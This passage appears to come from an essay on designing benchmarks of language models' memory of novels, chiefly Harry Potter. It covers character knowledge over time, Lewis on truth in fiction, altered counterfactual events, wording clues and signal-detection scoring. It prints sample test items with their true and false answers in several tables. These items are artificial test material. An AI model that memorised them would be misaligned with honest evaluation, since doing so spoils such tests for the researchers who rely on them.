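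- *Past-absence*: the event has happened but the character was not there, so the character should not claim to have been.
- *Past-only*: the event has happened, and the question is about its content, whether or not the character was there.

Applied to the broom, these rules give items like the following.

| Label | Who answers, and when | Question | What the answer should reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
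| Future | Harry, 1 September of his first year | "Tell me your feelings when Harry received a Nimbus 2000." | He knows nothing about it |
| Past-presence | Ron, Christmas of his first year | "Did you see the moment when Harry received a Nimbus 2000?" | He was there |
| Past-absence | Hermione, Christmas of her first year | The same question | She was not there, if the scene ends at the breakfast table |
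| Past-only | Harry, end of his first year | "Who gave Harry the Nimbus 2000?" | McGonagall did |

Ahn's own example is a clearer case of absence. At the start of their second year, Harry and Ron can't get through the magical barrier to the school train, so they travel in a flying car. Hermione has already gone through the barrier, so she is absent from the car scene wherever we end it.

The full set has 2,923 future items, 3,459 past-presence items, 1,886 past-absence items and 2,627 past-only items. Of the past-only items, 1,248 use altered versions of the events. Each summary produces 6.6 items on average, partly because the question about being present goes to every main character in the series, three for *Harry Potter* and five for *The Lord of the Rings*. Items from the same summary are not independent evidence, since a model that has never stored the event may fail several of them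 for the same reason.

The labels are also unevenly distributed. The character was present in 1,991 of the 2,736 *Harry Potter* questions about presence, so a model that always answered that the character was there would be right 73% of the time. In *The Lord of the Rings*, where the company splits up, the same answer would be right 57% of the time. Ahn's team avoided this problem in their main experiment by drawing 100 items of each kind.

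A character who was absent from an event can still know about it. Hermione can hear about the flying car afterwards, and under the past-absence label, she can talk about it as long as she doesn't claim to have been in it. To judge whether a character could know a fact, a tester therefore needs to record how the character learned it. Tang and colleagues distinguish four routes: taking part, watching, belonging to an organisation whose members have access to the information, and sharing the common knowledge of the story's world. In Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*, for example, members of the Reform Club can know about Phileas Fogg's photograph because it hangs in the club.

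One of their questions from *Dracula* shows why it matters how a character learns a fact. Lucy writes in her private diary that she has decided to imitate her friend Mina's habit of keeping one. A reader can know this, but nothing in the passage suggests that Dr. Seward does, so a model playing Seward should decline to answer.

### Checking the list by hand

Ahn and colleagues checked the results themselves and rejected 314 of 1,957 summaries, or 16%. (Their scene counts add up to 1,937, and they don't explain the difference.) Some rejected summaries described things that happen repeatedly, such as Harry struggling to cast spells with a blackthorn wand. Others left the time or the people unclear, with phrases such as "at a class". Of the 1,957 lists of participants, 1,907 were correct.

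They also kept 1,379 of 1,595 questions about the content of events. One rejected question asked who had warned Harry about Sirius Black, an escaped prisoner. It had more than one right answer because several characters had warned him at different times. Another rejected question contained its own answer.

Paid raters then checked a sample of 100 examples, with two raters judging each one. Of the 86 people who tried the first qualifying task, 42 passed. A second round left 29, and 19 of them did the final work. They rated 88% of the summaries and 89% of the questions as good, and 92% of the participant lists as accurate. The two raters agreed on the summaries 78% of the time, and their Gwet's AC1 score was 0.74. This measure of agreement is similar to kappa but more reliable when nearly all the ratings are the same.

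So about one summary in eight still looked faulty after the researchers filtered them. Some of these ratings may come from raters applying different standards. It is also hard to judge from one scene whether an event is unique, and the instructions said only that raters should "ideally" be fans or have some familiarity with the novels.

A more serious gap is that neither the researchers' criteria nor the raters' covered whether a later chapter shows a summary to be false. Both groups judged summaries by whether they were unique and clear.

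### When the text misleads

For example, "Snape jinxed Harry's broom" would be a unique and clear summary of what the characters believe during Harry's first Quidditch match, but it is false. In the match, which wizards play on broomsticks, Harry's Nimbus 2000 nearly throws him off. Hermione sees Snape muttering with his eyes on Harry and concludes that he is jinxing the broom. In the last chapter, Harry learns that another teacher, Quirrell, jinxed it and that Snape was trying to save him.

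It is safer to record only what the scene establishes, that Hermione saw Snape muttering. Someone who has read the whole series should then check the entry. Tang and colleagues built each character's memories one scene at a time, without access to later chapters. This method is right for recording what a character believes at the time, but not for deciding what is true.

An unreliable narrator creates the same difficulty for a whole book. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) discusses a small example, an Australian song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts that he is the best at everything. In the song's story, Dave is lying about his skills. A tester can list the boast as an event without listing the skills he claims as facts. This works only if the tester can tell that the narrator is unreliable, and in some novels readers can't sort the true statements from the false.

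The canon can also contradict itself. In Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Dr. Watson's old war wound is sometimes in his shoulder and sometimes in his leg. Lewis considers two ways to handle this, and both begin by dividing the stories into consistent parts. Under *intersection*, a claim is true only if it is true in every part, so Watson has a wound but it has no definite location. Under *union*, a claim is true if it is true in at least one part, so it is true that he has a shoulder wound and true that he has a leg wound, but not true that he has both. Lewis came to prefer union because it keeps everything Doyle wrote. Intersection is more practical for a test, because under union a question about the wound's location would have two right answers.

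### Facts that nobody states

No novel states everything that is true in it. In Lewis (1978), *Truth in fiction*, the proposal is to imagine that somebody is telling the story as known fact, and to ask what else would then be true. Let $W_F$ be the set of possible worlds in which somebody tells the story $F$ as known fact, let $a$ be the actual world, and let $d(w,a)$ rank worlds by how much they differ from ours. Lewis's first version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives in full, makes a claim $\varphi$ true in the story if

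$$\exists\, w \in W_F \text{ where } \varphi \text{ holds, such that } d(w,a) < d(v,a) \text{ for every } v \in W_F \text{ where } \varphi \text{ fails.}$$

To test whether a claim is true in a novel, we change the real world only as much as the story requires and see whether the claim holds. Sherlock Holmes has a liver, although Doyle never mentions it, because a world in which a human detective lacked one would differ from ours in a way the story doesn't require. But nothing determines whether his liver is of average size. Brooms fly in *Harry Potter* because the text overrides what we know about real brooms, but it doesn't override what we know about human anatomy, so McGonagall still has a liver.

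The first version makes truth in a story depend on facts that its readers may not know. In one of Doyle's stories, Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope and killed somebody. If snakes of that species can't climb ropes, the first version implies that Holmes was wrong, but in the story he is clearly right. Lewis's second version therefore replaces the actual world with the worlds that match the shared, open beliefs of the community where the story originated. This version suits a tester better, because the answer to a question about a novel shouldn't depend on obscure facts about snakes.

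A series raises a difficulty for both versions, because a sequel can overturn what an earlier book only implied. In *Explicitism about Truth in Fiction*, D'Alessandro uses this to argue that there are no implied truths at all. The argument covers any claim that a book neither states nor denies, such as that Holmes doesn't have a third nostril. The author could have written a sequel that gives him one, and the combined story would be silly but consistent. If the claim had already been true in the original, the sequel would have contradicted it, so the claim was never true there.

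A reader of the first two *Harry Potter* books, for example, would reasonably assume that Ron's pet, Scabbers, is an ordinary rat, but the third book reveals that he is a wizard in disguise. A tester who treated only the first two books as canon would have marked the false claim that Scabbers is an ordinary rat as implied.

I think the argument matters less for a test than for a theory of fiction, because a tester can decide which texts count as canon and ask only questions whose answers those texts support.

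D'Alessandro also accepts that readers should keep assuming Holmes has two nostrils until they have a reason not to. The argument also casts doubt on stated facts, since a sequel could reveal that the earlier narrator was deluded, and D'Alessandro admits to having no answer to this problem. For a tester, this means that an implied truth is provisional and holds only for a named set of books.

### Marking each claim

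The tester can now mark every claim as stated, implied or undetermined. A claim is *stated* if a sentence in the canon makes it and no other passage undermines it, and the tester records the page. If there is no such sentence, the claim is *implied* if it could be false only by adding something to the story that neither the text nor ordinary background beliefs suggest. Otherwise it is *undetermined*.

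| Claim | Mark, with the seven novels as canon | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A note signed by McGonagall came with the broom | Stated | The text of the note is in the chapter |
| McGonagall sent Harry the broom | Implied | The signature makes her the sender unless somebody forged it, and nothing suggests a forgery |
| McGonagall paid for the broom herself | Undetermined | She could have used her own money or the school's |
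| Dumbledore is gay | Undetermined | Rowling's statement is outside the canon |
| Snape jinxed the broom | False | Harry learns in the last chapter that Quirrell did it |

Even the summary of the broom scene goes slightly beyond the text, since "a gift from Professor McGonagall" could suggest that she paid. "Implied" is also a looser standard than strict derivability, which fails if a note could have been forged. Two people should therefore mark the claims independently and drop any they can't agree on. Stated and implied claims can both go on the list of true events, preferably with separate scores. Undetermined claims are useful for questions whose right answer is that the matter can't be determined from the books.

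### What a tester can release

The finished list may contain a lot of copyrighted text. Ahn and colleagues estimate that their dataset includes about 40% of the novels' text. The questions average 29 words and the labels 543, because many labels contain the scene itself, which an automatic judge uses to check answers. The researchers argue that including this text is fair use under US law, since the dataset serves non-commercial research and doesn't replace the books. They restrict access to people who agree to use the dataset only for research.

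Tang and colleagues mostly avoided the copyright problem by choosing older books. Six of their eight novels are in the public domain, and the team releases only short excerpts. A tester who needs *Harry Potter* could instead publish the summaries, labels and chapter numbers, with a program that finds the scenes in the user's own copy. That would greatly reduce the copied text, but the answers would still be public, and developers could include them in the training data of later models.

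## Writing events that did not happen

If every statement in a test is true, a model that answers "true" to everything gets a perfect score. A tester therefore also needs counterfactual events, which are usually altered true ones, such as Professor Snape giving Harry the broom.

A good counterfactual event is plausible in the fictional world but false everywhere in the canon, not only in the scene it came from. It differs from the true event in one respect, so the tester knows which detail a model got wrong, and matches it in length and style, so its wording doesn't give it away. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025), in *CLIPPER*, set nearly the same conditions when they used a language model to write 19,000 true and false claims about 479 public-domain works of fiction. They asked the model to change one detail of each fact so that the result sounded plausible, was clearly wrong given the whole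 book, and resembled the original in length and sentence structure.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a tester changes the broom instead of the giver and writes "Harry received a Firebolt from Professor McGonagall." The sentence is false for the scene in the first book. But in the third book, McGonagall takes Harry's new Firebolt to check it for curses and later gives it back, so a model that has memorised the events of the series could reasonably answer "true".

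Pham and colleagues found a similar problem in the false claim that Anne, in *Anne of the Island*, rejects three marriage proposals because she doesn't love any of the men. They marked it as invalid because it is partly right. Anne either does not love the men or has not yet noticed that she does.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote claims from the full text of each book, about 6 of the 52 checked by hand were invalid. Working from a summary and chapter outlines instead greatly reduced duplicate claims and references to the wrong chapters, but about 6 of 66 claims were still invalid. A tester who uses a model to write false events will probably have to discard around one in ten, and the person who checks them needs to know the whole series.

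### Six ways to alter an event

Ahn and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo alter each true event in one of six ways. They illustrated all six with an event from the end of the second *Harry Potter* book. Dobby is a house-elf, a magical servant who becomes free if his master gives him clothing. Harry tricks Dobby's master, Lucius Malfoy, into throwing away a sock, and Dobby catches it.

| What changes | "True" version in the prompt | Altered version |
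|---|---|---|
| Character | Harry tricked Malfoy into freeing Dobby | Harry tricked Snape into freeing Dobby |
| Key object | Harry used his own sock | Harry used a spellbook |
| Location | It happened in Malfoy Manor | It happened in the Gryffindor common room |
| Action | Malfoy threw the sock away | Malfoy donated the sock to charity |
| Something nonexistent added | Harry and Malfoy were the main characters involved | A ghost named Sir Pudding was involved too |
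| Character's knowledge | Harry knew the sock would free Dobby | Harry thought the sock was a useless gift |

Several of these would make poor test items. The "true" location is wrong, because Malfoy throws the sock away at Hogwarts, Harry's school. A pair made from that row would contain two false statements and would penalise a model that has memorised the scene. No ghost called Sir Pudding appears in the novels, so a model can reject that statement because of the unfamiliar name, without having memorised anything about Dobby. The donation to charity is almost as easy to reject, since it is out of character for Malfoy.

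The Snape version is more subtle. Only a house-elf's master can free him, so a model that knows Dobby serves the Malfoys can infer that the statement is false without remembering how Harry freed him. Snape works better as the sender of the broom, because any teacher could have sent a parcel. Replacing a character, object or place therefore seems the most useful kind of change, as long as the replacement could have filled the same role.

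Ahn and colleagues then turned the altered events into questions for the model to correct, like the one about why Snape gave Harry the broom. They asked such questions only about events in a character's past, because a character can't correct a mistake about an event that is still in the future. The questions covered what happened in an event and left out whether the character was there, which has no clear answer if the event never happened.

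The researchers kept 78% of these questions, compared with 86% of the questions about true events. Some of the rejected questions had no false premise. One example the researchers gave to raters was the question of what Harry's aunt had told him to prepare for a birthday breakfast, which has a true answer (bacon). In another example, GPT-4 Turbo was supposed to change the action but replaced Ron with his sister Ginny. That question still has a false premise, but it would spoil a comparison between kinds of alteration.

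Even a question that passes such a check can have a mismatched answer. In one published item, the question is why Harry and Ron *considered* swimming to Hogwarts after they missed the school train. The reference answer is that they did not *decide* to swim. They could have considered swimming and decided against it, so the answer doesn't correct the claim in the question.

### Changing the order, the cause or the plot

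The six alterations mostly replace one thing with another. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in summaries of long novels, adds changes to the relations between events. The researchers used human-written summaries of 29 Chinese novels and of chapters from English books, and had models insert errors of eight kinds. Five of these concern names, numbers, relationships between people, reversed statements (such as "she agreed" for "she refused") and details of what happened. The other three are more unusual:

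- *False order.* The model looks for two events that follow one another and swaps them.
- *False cause.* The model reverses a cause and its effect, or presents two unrelated events as cause and effect. In one example, somebody buys flowers and somebody else later invites a friend to dinner, and the altered version makes the flowers the reason for the dinner.
- *Fabricated event.* The model adds a sentence that continues the story after an event has ended, or repeats an earlier event as if it were happening for the first time.

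The first two adapt easily to *Harry Potter*. Harry's broom arrives before Halloween, so a version with a false order has it arrive after Halloween. McGonagall sends the broom because Harry has joined the Quidditch team, so a version with a false cause has him join the team because she sent him a broom. These alterations keep the same names and nearly the same words as the true account, so a model that only associates "McGonagall", "Harry" and "broom" will not be able to tell the true and false versions apart.

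*LongNovel* defines fabricated events as actions or states that the source text doesn't support. That standard is reasonable for a summary but too weak for a list of false events, because a novel leaves out most of what its characters do. The truth of "Harry lent the Nimbus 2000 to Neville for an afternoon" is undetermined, because the series neither mentions it nor rules it out. "Harry broke the Nimbus 2000 beyond repair at his first practice" is false, because he flies the same broom until the Whomping Willow smashes it in the third book. A tester should therefore give each invented event a consequence that a later passage contradicts.

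Some alterations are much harder for models to detect than others. In the LongNovel test, GPT-5.2 found 82.8% of the number errors but only 36.3% of the order errors. The researchers counted an error as found only if the model's explanation identified it, which ruled out lucky guesses. The two people who checked a sample of the summaries agreed least about order errors, but their kappa for these was still 0.82, so doubtful labels are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

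The models had the novel's text available, so these figures measure reading rather than recall. A closed-book test could have the same problem, because a model might remember two events well without having stored their order. A tester should score each kind of alteration separately. Otherwise, a model's score could fall just because a new version of the test has more order errors.

### Splicing a contradiction into a story

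A counterfactual event can also contradict the text in the prompt. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built stories with this kind of plot hole and asked models to find it. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of statements that are true in a story $f$. A statement $\phi_e$ in that set is a *continuity error* if the others imply that it is false:

$$\text{isTrue}(f, \mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi_e\}) \implies \text{isTrue}(f, \neg\phi_e).$$

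A fuller version of the definition, following Lewis's account of truth in fiction, adds the background beliefs that readers bring to a story. In *Citizen Kane*, for example, reporters investigate the last words of a man who died alone. The plot hole depends on viewers knowing that no one hears the last words of someone who dies alone, which the film never states.

To make a contradiction, Ahuja and colleagues changed an early fact, rewrote the story to fit the change, and then put the original opening back:

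1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists facts about the characters and setting from the first act and rates how much each matters later, on a four-point scale. The researchers keep only facts with a middling rating. Changing a trivial fact would leave the rest of the story as it was, and changing a central one could turn it into nonsense.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
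4. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. They discard stories in which either later act is unchanged or the rewriting made more than five changes. GPT-4o then judges the changed lines five times, and a story survives if it finds a contradiction at least four times.
6. At least three people read each surviving story, and a majority must agree that the contradiction is real.

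Applying this to *Harry Potter* could produce a text in which McGonagall signs the note that comes with the broom and Harry later thanks Snape for the gift.

People accepted about 70% of the roughly 300 altered stories that GPT-4o had already approved, which left 207. The researchers added 207 unaltered ones to make a test of 414 short fairy tales, myths and similar stories, averaging about 730 words each. A second test has 97 altered and 103 unaltered fairy tales, averaging about 2,700 words each.

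Nine English majors judged 50 of the shorter stories, with three responses to each story, and were right 76% of the time. On the full set of shorter stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 76%, OpenAI's o1 scored up to 71% and GPT-4o up to 64%. On the longer stories, o1 had the best score, 61%, but always answering "no error" would have scored 51%. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

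The models sometimes treated magic in a fairy tale as a contradiction or missed that a character was bluffing. People seldom made these mistakes and mostly erred by overlooking a detail. The models also differed in how readily they reported an error. GPT-4 Turbo, when told to reason step by step, flagged only 17% of the altered stories, but 90% of its flags were correct. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 99% of the altered stories but judged only about half of all the stories correctly, so it must have flagged nearly all the unaltered ones too.

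A spliced story tests inference more directly than an altered event does, because the prompt contains everything a reader needs to find the contradiction. A model could still identify an altered story without working out the contradiction. The shorter stories come from Project Gutenberg, so the model might remember the original and notice the change. It might also recognise the style of the machine-rewritten lines, which appear only in the altered stories.

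Ahuja and colleagues partly address both problems with a second task, in which the model must also identify a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. A tester could go further by including complete rewritten stories, with the opening changed as well, which would have the same machine-written style and the same departures from the original but no contradiction.

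### Plausible falsehoods and unlikely truths

A model may reject "Malfoy donated the sock to charity" because it has memorised the scene or only because the statement is unlikely. A tester who mistakes this kind of inference for memory will overestimate how much the model has memorised.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, studied what makes a sentence seem likely to a language model. They compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to sentences that differed in one word. All were base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or answer questions. The sentences varied in whether the event was possible, whether it was typical, and whether the last word was related to the rest of the sentence:

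| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The models usually gave a higher probability to a typical event than to an impossible one, such as "doctor" over "stamp". They did worse when the possible event was unusual, and worse still when the impossible word was related to the context. In the hardest comparison, "guest" against "medication", no model did better than chance, and many gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half of the time. Michaelov and colleagues found the same pattern in Mandarin.

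Using larger models didn't help either. The tests covered ten sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training. Performance on most comparisons improved during training, but on the hardest one it never rose above chance.

The English tests had only 154 sentence pairs each and the Mandarin ones 57. The impossible events were all of one kind, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living being can do. A chat model that can reason before it answers may do much better. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a sentence's probability as a measure of whether a model believes it. They also show how a badly chosen replacement could affect a test. A model can reject counterfactual events that bring in unrelated people and objects because the words don't belong together, but may accept events whose replacements are closely related to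 the scene.

Sometimes the false version of an event is more plausible than the true one. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a 2026 blog post by shubhamg, describes a small trial on an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry denies watching a soap opera and takes a lie-detector test. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. When a hastily typed message correctly described Jerry as the one with something to hide, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 19 of 30 attempts. In one reply, it said George took the test and attributed George's best-known line to Jerry, which made the false scene consistent.

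The same model was wrong only once in 180 attempts when asked directly who took the test, so it could usually recall the fact. Claude Opus 5 wrongly corrected the user in 2 of 30 attempts with the original message, and Claude Fable 5 in none. These figures come from one blogger's trial of a single question, so they show that such errors happen but not how common they are. The blogger's wider checks suggested that most facts about fiction are not affected.

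*Harry Potter* offers many opportunities to use this effect. In Harry's first year, Snape referees Gryffindor's match against Hufflepuff, although Madam Hooch, the flying teacher, is the obvious person to do it. A tester can make one pair from this match and another from the broom:

| True event | Counterfactual event | Which seems likelier without memory of the scene? |
|---|---|---|
| McGonagall sent Harry the Nimbus 2000 | Snape sent Harry the Nimbus 2000 | The true one |
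| Snape refereed the match against Hufflepuff | Madam Hooch refereed the match against Hufflepuff | The false one |

A model that can infer what the characters would probably do but hasn't memorised the events will get the first pair right and the second wrong, while a model that has memorised both events will get both right. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, choosing by plausibility alone gives no overall advantage, and the difference in accuracy between the two kinds shows how much a model relies on plausibility. To sort the pairs, the tester can show short descriptions of the characters to people who haven't read the books and ask them which event seems more likely.

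### Clues in the wording

A false statement's length or wording can reveal that it is false, even if its content is plausible. In Ahn and colleagues' example of changed knowledge, the true sentence has 7 words and the false one has 18, because the false one also explains what Harry thought instead. If false statements were longer throughout a test, a model could score well by calling short statements true. "Harry doubted the sock would free Dobby" would match the true sentence more closely. *LongNovel* bans words such as "again" and "once more" when it asks for a fabricated event that repeats an earlier one, because they would hint that the event had been added.

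A model that writes false events may choose Snape as the replacement so often that his name also becomes a clue that a statement is false. One remedy is to swap details between two true events. Harry gets the Nimbus 2000 from McGonagall and his owl from Hagrid. Swapping the givers produces two false statements, so each name and each gift appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. The tester still has to check both new statements against the canon.

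To find clues that nobody anticipated, the tester can train a simple classifier on the statements alone, perhaps using only their length, punctuation, negative words and choice of names. Both members of a pair must go into the same set, training or test, since the classifier could otherwise use one to judge the other. Without clues, it should get about 50% right. On 400 held-out statements the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a score much above 55% suggests that the wording needs fixing.

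*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) applied a check like this to a different task, telling machine-written scientific documents from human ones. A simple classifier that ignored the documents' content matched or beat the winners of the competitions that had used the same data. In some of the collections the main clue was whitespace, which came from how the human documents had been gathered. The paper recommends publishing such a classifier's score with every dataset, which would be easy to do for a list of true and false events.

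A second check uses a model that doesn't know the series, which may detect clues that a simple classifier misses. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on thousands of their claims, together with the books, then tested them on claims about other books without giving the text or title. The models judged both claims in a pair correctly 25.2%, 22.9% and 13.8% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. If the false claims had shared an obvious style, the models could have learned it and scored above chance. However, the training also included the books, which made the models less likely to learn from the wording, so a classifier given only the statements is a stricter test.

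It's hard to find a capable model that doesn't know *Harry Potter*. The tester can instead replace the names with neutral labels such as "a teacher" and "a pupil", or ask people who haven't read the books to pick the true event. If these readers are right in 60% of pairs, 60% is the right baseline for judging a model's memory, not 50%. Their score reflects plausibility as well as wording, so comparing it with the classifier's score gives a rough idea of which of the two is the bigger problem.

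### Scoring true and false claims

The simplest score is the share of single statements that a model judges correctly. With equal numbers of true and false statements, a model that guesses at random gets 50%, and so does one that always answers "true". Pham and colleagues followed NoCha, an earlier test on novels, in scoring *claim pairs* instead. Each pair has a true and a false statement that differ in one detail, and the model must judge both correctly for the pair to count. Random guessing then gets 25%, because the model has to be right twice, and always answering "true" gets 0%.

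Pair scoring exposes a model that gives everything the same answer, but it doesn't separate two things that affect every true-or-false test: how well the model can tell true events from false ones, and how willing it is to answer "true". Psychologists separate these with *signal detection theory*. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of true events that the model calls true. Let $F$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of counterfactual events that it also calls true. Then

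$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. The first quantity, $d'$ ("d-prime"), measures how well the model separates true events from false ones, and is 0 if it can't separate them. The second, $c$, measures bias and is negative if the model tends to answer "true".

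Two models can both judge 75% of statements correctly but have different values of $d'$. Model A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, which gives $d' = 1.28 - (-0.25) \approx 1.53$. Model B has rates of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives $d' = 0.674 - (-0.674) \approx 1.35$.

| | Hits | False alarms | Statements correct | Pairs correct | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
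| Always "true" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% | undefined | undefined |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 75% | 54% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% | 56% | 1.35 | 0 |

The formula for the pair scores of models A and B, $H \times (1 - F)$, assumes that a model's two answers within a pair are independent. In practice the answers may not be independent, so the tester should count the pairs directly.

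The three measures rank the models differently. The models tie on single statements, model B is slightly ahead on pairs, and model A is ahead on $d'$. Model A separates true from false better but accepts statements too readily. Without that bias, the same $d'$ would give it about 78% of statements correct. $d'$ is therefore the more useful measure for testing how much a model remembers, while the false-alarm rate is more useful for testing whether it will accept false claims.

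The *LongNovel* results contain a real example. On its shortest texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 76% of the accurate summaries and caught 75% of the faulty ones, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 93% and caught 58%. Both averaged 75.5%, but $d'$ is about 1.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.68 for DeepSeek-V3. With only 100 summaries of each kind, the standard error of each $d'$ value is roughly 0.2, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in bias is much clearer, with DeepSeek-V3 more inclined to accept summaries whether or not they were accurate.

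The formula assumes that the model's internal score for how true a statement is follows a normal curve, with the same spread for true and false events. It also breaks down if a model gets every true event right, because $z(1)$ is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a response to each count before calculating the rates.

Another way to remove the bias towards "true" is to show both statements together, in random order, and ask the model which event happened. If the same assumptions hold, model A should then be right in about 86% of pairs and model B in about 83%. This format makes the choice of counterfactuals even more important, because a model that remembers neither event can still pick the one that sounds more likely.

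## Asking questions that recall alone cannot answer

A model that has memorised every event in *Harry Potter* can tell true events from counterfactual ones without inference. Testing inference requires questions whose answers the model is unlikely to have memorised, even if it has memorised all the events behind them. A series of novels can be used to write at least three kinds of such questions: which of two distant events came first, what a character knows or would do at a given moment, and what follows from a counterfactual premise.

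### Putting distant events in order

Consider the question "Which happened first: Professor Lockhart losing his memory, or the Whomping Willow smashing Harry's Nimbus 2000?" A correct answer takes three steps:

1. Recall that Ron's broken wand erases Lockhart's memory at the end of Harry's second year.
2. Recall that the tree smashes the broom in Harry's third year.
3. Compare the two dates and conclude that Lockhart lost his memory first.

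Study guides describe both events but are unlikely to compare them. The 914 *Harry Potter* summaries used in *TIMECHARA* can form 417,241 pairs (914 × 913 / 2), and fans have surely discussed only a tiny fraction of these.

The comparison is easy once a model knows the year of each event, so this is a fairly light test of inference. Pairs from the same book are harder. Harry receives the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas in his first year, and Snape referees the match against Hufflepuff later that school year, so knowing which book the events come from doesn't settle their order. The tester should avoid pairs in which one event depends on the other, such as Harry receiving his broom and a tree smashing it, because anyone can work out the order without knowing the books.

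A wrong answer to a question like this may be a failure of memory. Suppose a model recalls each of $k$ facts with probability $r$ and combines them correctly with probability $s$. If these are independent and we ignore lucky guesses, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = r^k s.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and three facts, a model that never makes a mistake in combining them ($s = 1$) still gets only 73% of the questions right. The tester should therefore also ask about each fact separately, then calculate a second score using only the combined questions for which the model knew every fact. The separate questions belong in separate conversations, because otherwise the prompt for the combined question would include the model's earlier answers.

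### What a character knows at a given moment

Stories also let a tester ask about a character's beliefs, which can differ from the truth. For example, a tester could ask, "It is Christmas Day in Harry's first year. Who does Ron think jinxed Harry's broom?"

1. The match took place in November, so Ron knows about the jinx.
2. Hermione told Ron during the match that Snape was responsible.
3. Harry doesn't learn that it was Quirrell until the end of the school year, so Ron can't know this at Christmas.
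4. Ron therefore thinks it was Snape.

Suppose a model is asked who Ron thinks jinxed Harry's broom, at a point in his first year when he still suspects Snape. A model that recalls only who did it will answer "Quirrell". But it may also have memorised "Snape", since many plot summaries mention the children's suspicions. A good remedy is to ask the same question about the start of Ron's second year, when the answer is Quirrell because Harry has told him what happened. No single memorised answer is correct for both dates.

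Ahn and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge in *TIMECHARA*, prompting the model not to mention anything later than the character's moment in the story. They sampled 600 of their questions: 200 about future events, 100 about events the character had witnessed, 100 about events the character had missed, and 200 about the content of past events. Half of the questions in this last group contained altered events for the model to correct. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers against the labels.

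They also tried a method that splits the work into steps, all carried out by the same model. The model first identifies the book and chapter of the event in the question and decides whether the event is in the character's future. If it is, the prompt for the final answer includes a note that the event is in the future and that the character shouldn't discuss it. If it isn't, the model decides whether the character was present at the event. If the character was absent, the prompt includes a similar note. The 2024 results for GPT-4o were as follows.

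| Kind of question | Plain instructions | Separate steps for time and presence |
|---|---|---|
| Future event | 46% | 94.5% |
| Past event, character absent | 74% | 84% |
| Past event, character present | 90% | 83% |
| Content of a past event | 65.5% | 68.5% |

GPT-4o is now an old model, but the jump from 46% to 94.5% still helps explain what goes wrong when a model reveals the future.

The low score has at least three possible explanations. The model may not have memorised when the event happened. It may have memorised this but fail to infer that the character can't know about the event yet. Or it may infer this and still answer as if the character knew, perhaps because a question such as "Tell me your feelings when Harry received a Nimbus 2000" implies that the event has happened and the model answers accordingly.

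The first explanation can account for only a small part of GPT-4o's errors. The extra steps added no information from the novels, so the model must have been able to place most of the events from memory. An inability to withhold is also unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-4o withheld almost everything once a note identified the event as future. The plain prompt already included a general instruction to withhold, so the note mainly added the conclusion that the instruction applied to that event.

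Most likely, then, GPT-4o could compare the dates but usually didn't unless asked. A general instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on future events only from 46.5% to 48.5%, while the separate steps raised it to 92.5%. The separate steps raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 29% to 47.5%, so that weaker model probably had trouble with the dates themselves or with following the note.

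This evidence isn't conclusive, because the note also repeated the instruction to withhold, and the repetition may have helped. The score on events the character had witnessed also fell from 90% to 83%, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to occasional mistakes in the added steps. With 100 questions, a fall of that size could be due to chance. The 83% score still shows that the model wasn't denying knowledge of everything.

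A tester can separate the explanations more directly by asking each question both outside the role and in it. Outside the role, the tester might ask, "At the end of his first year, does Harry know that he will travel to school in a flying car?" In the role, the question becomes, "Harry, how did you feel in the flying car?" A model that answers the first question correctly but describes the journey when playing Harry has failed to withhold information that Harry doesn't have yet. If it gets the first question wrong, the error comes from memory or inference, and asking for the date of the journey will help to show which.

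### How a character would act

Knowing what a character has experienced is not enough to tell how the character would behave. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of asking the same question at different moments and extends it to characters' values and relationships. It describes each change as an *arc*, which runs along a single psychological dimension and has several phases. One of Harry's arcs runs from wanting to punish wrongdoers in the first book to forgiving them in the fifth.

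Each test item presents the character with the same situation at every phase. In one, a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks for help. Harry is expected to refuse in an early phase, hesitate in a middle one and agree in a late one. A model that has stored a fixed idea of Harry as brave and kind will tend to give the same answer each time.

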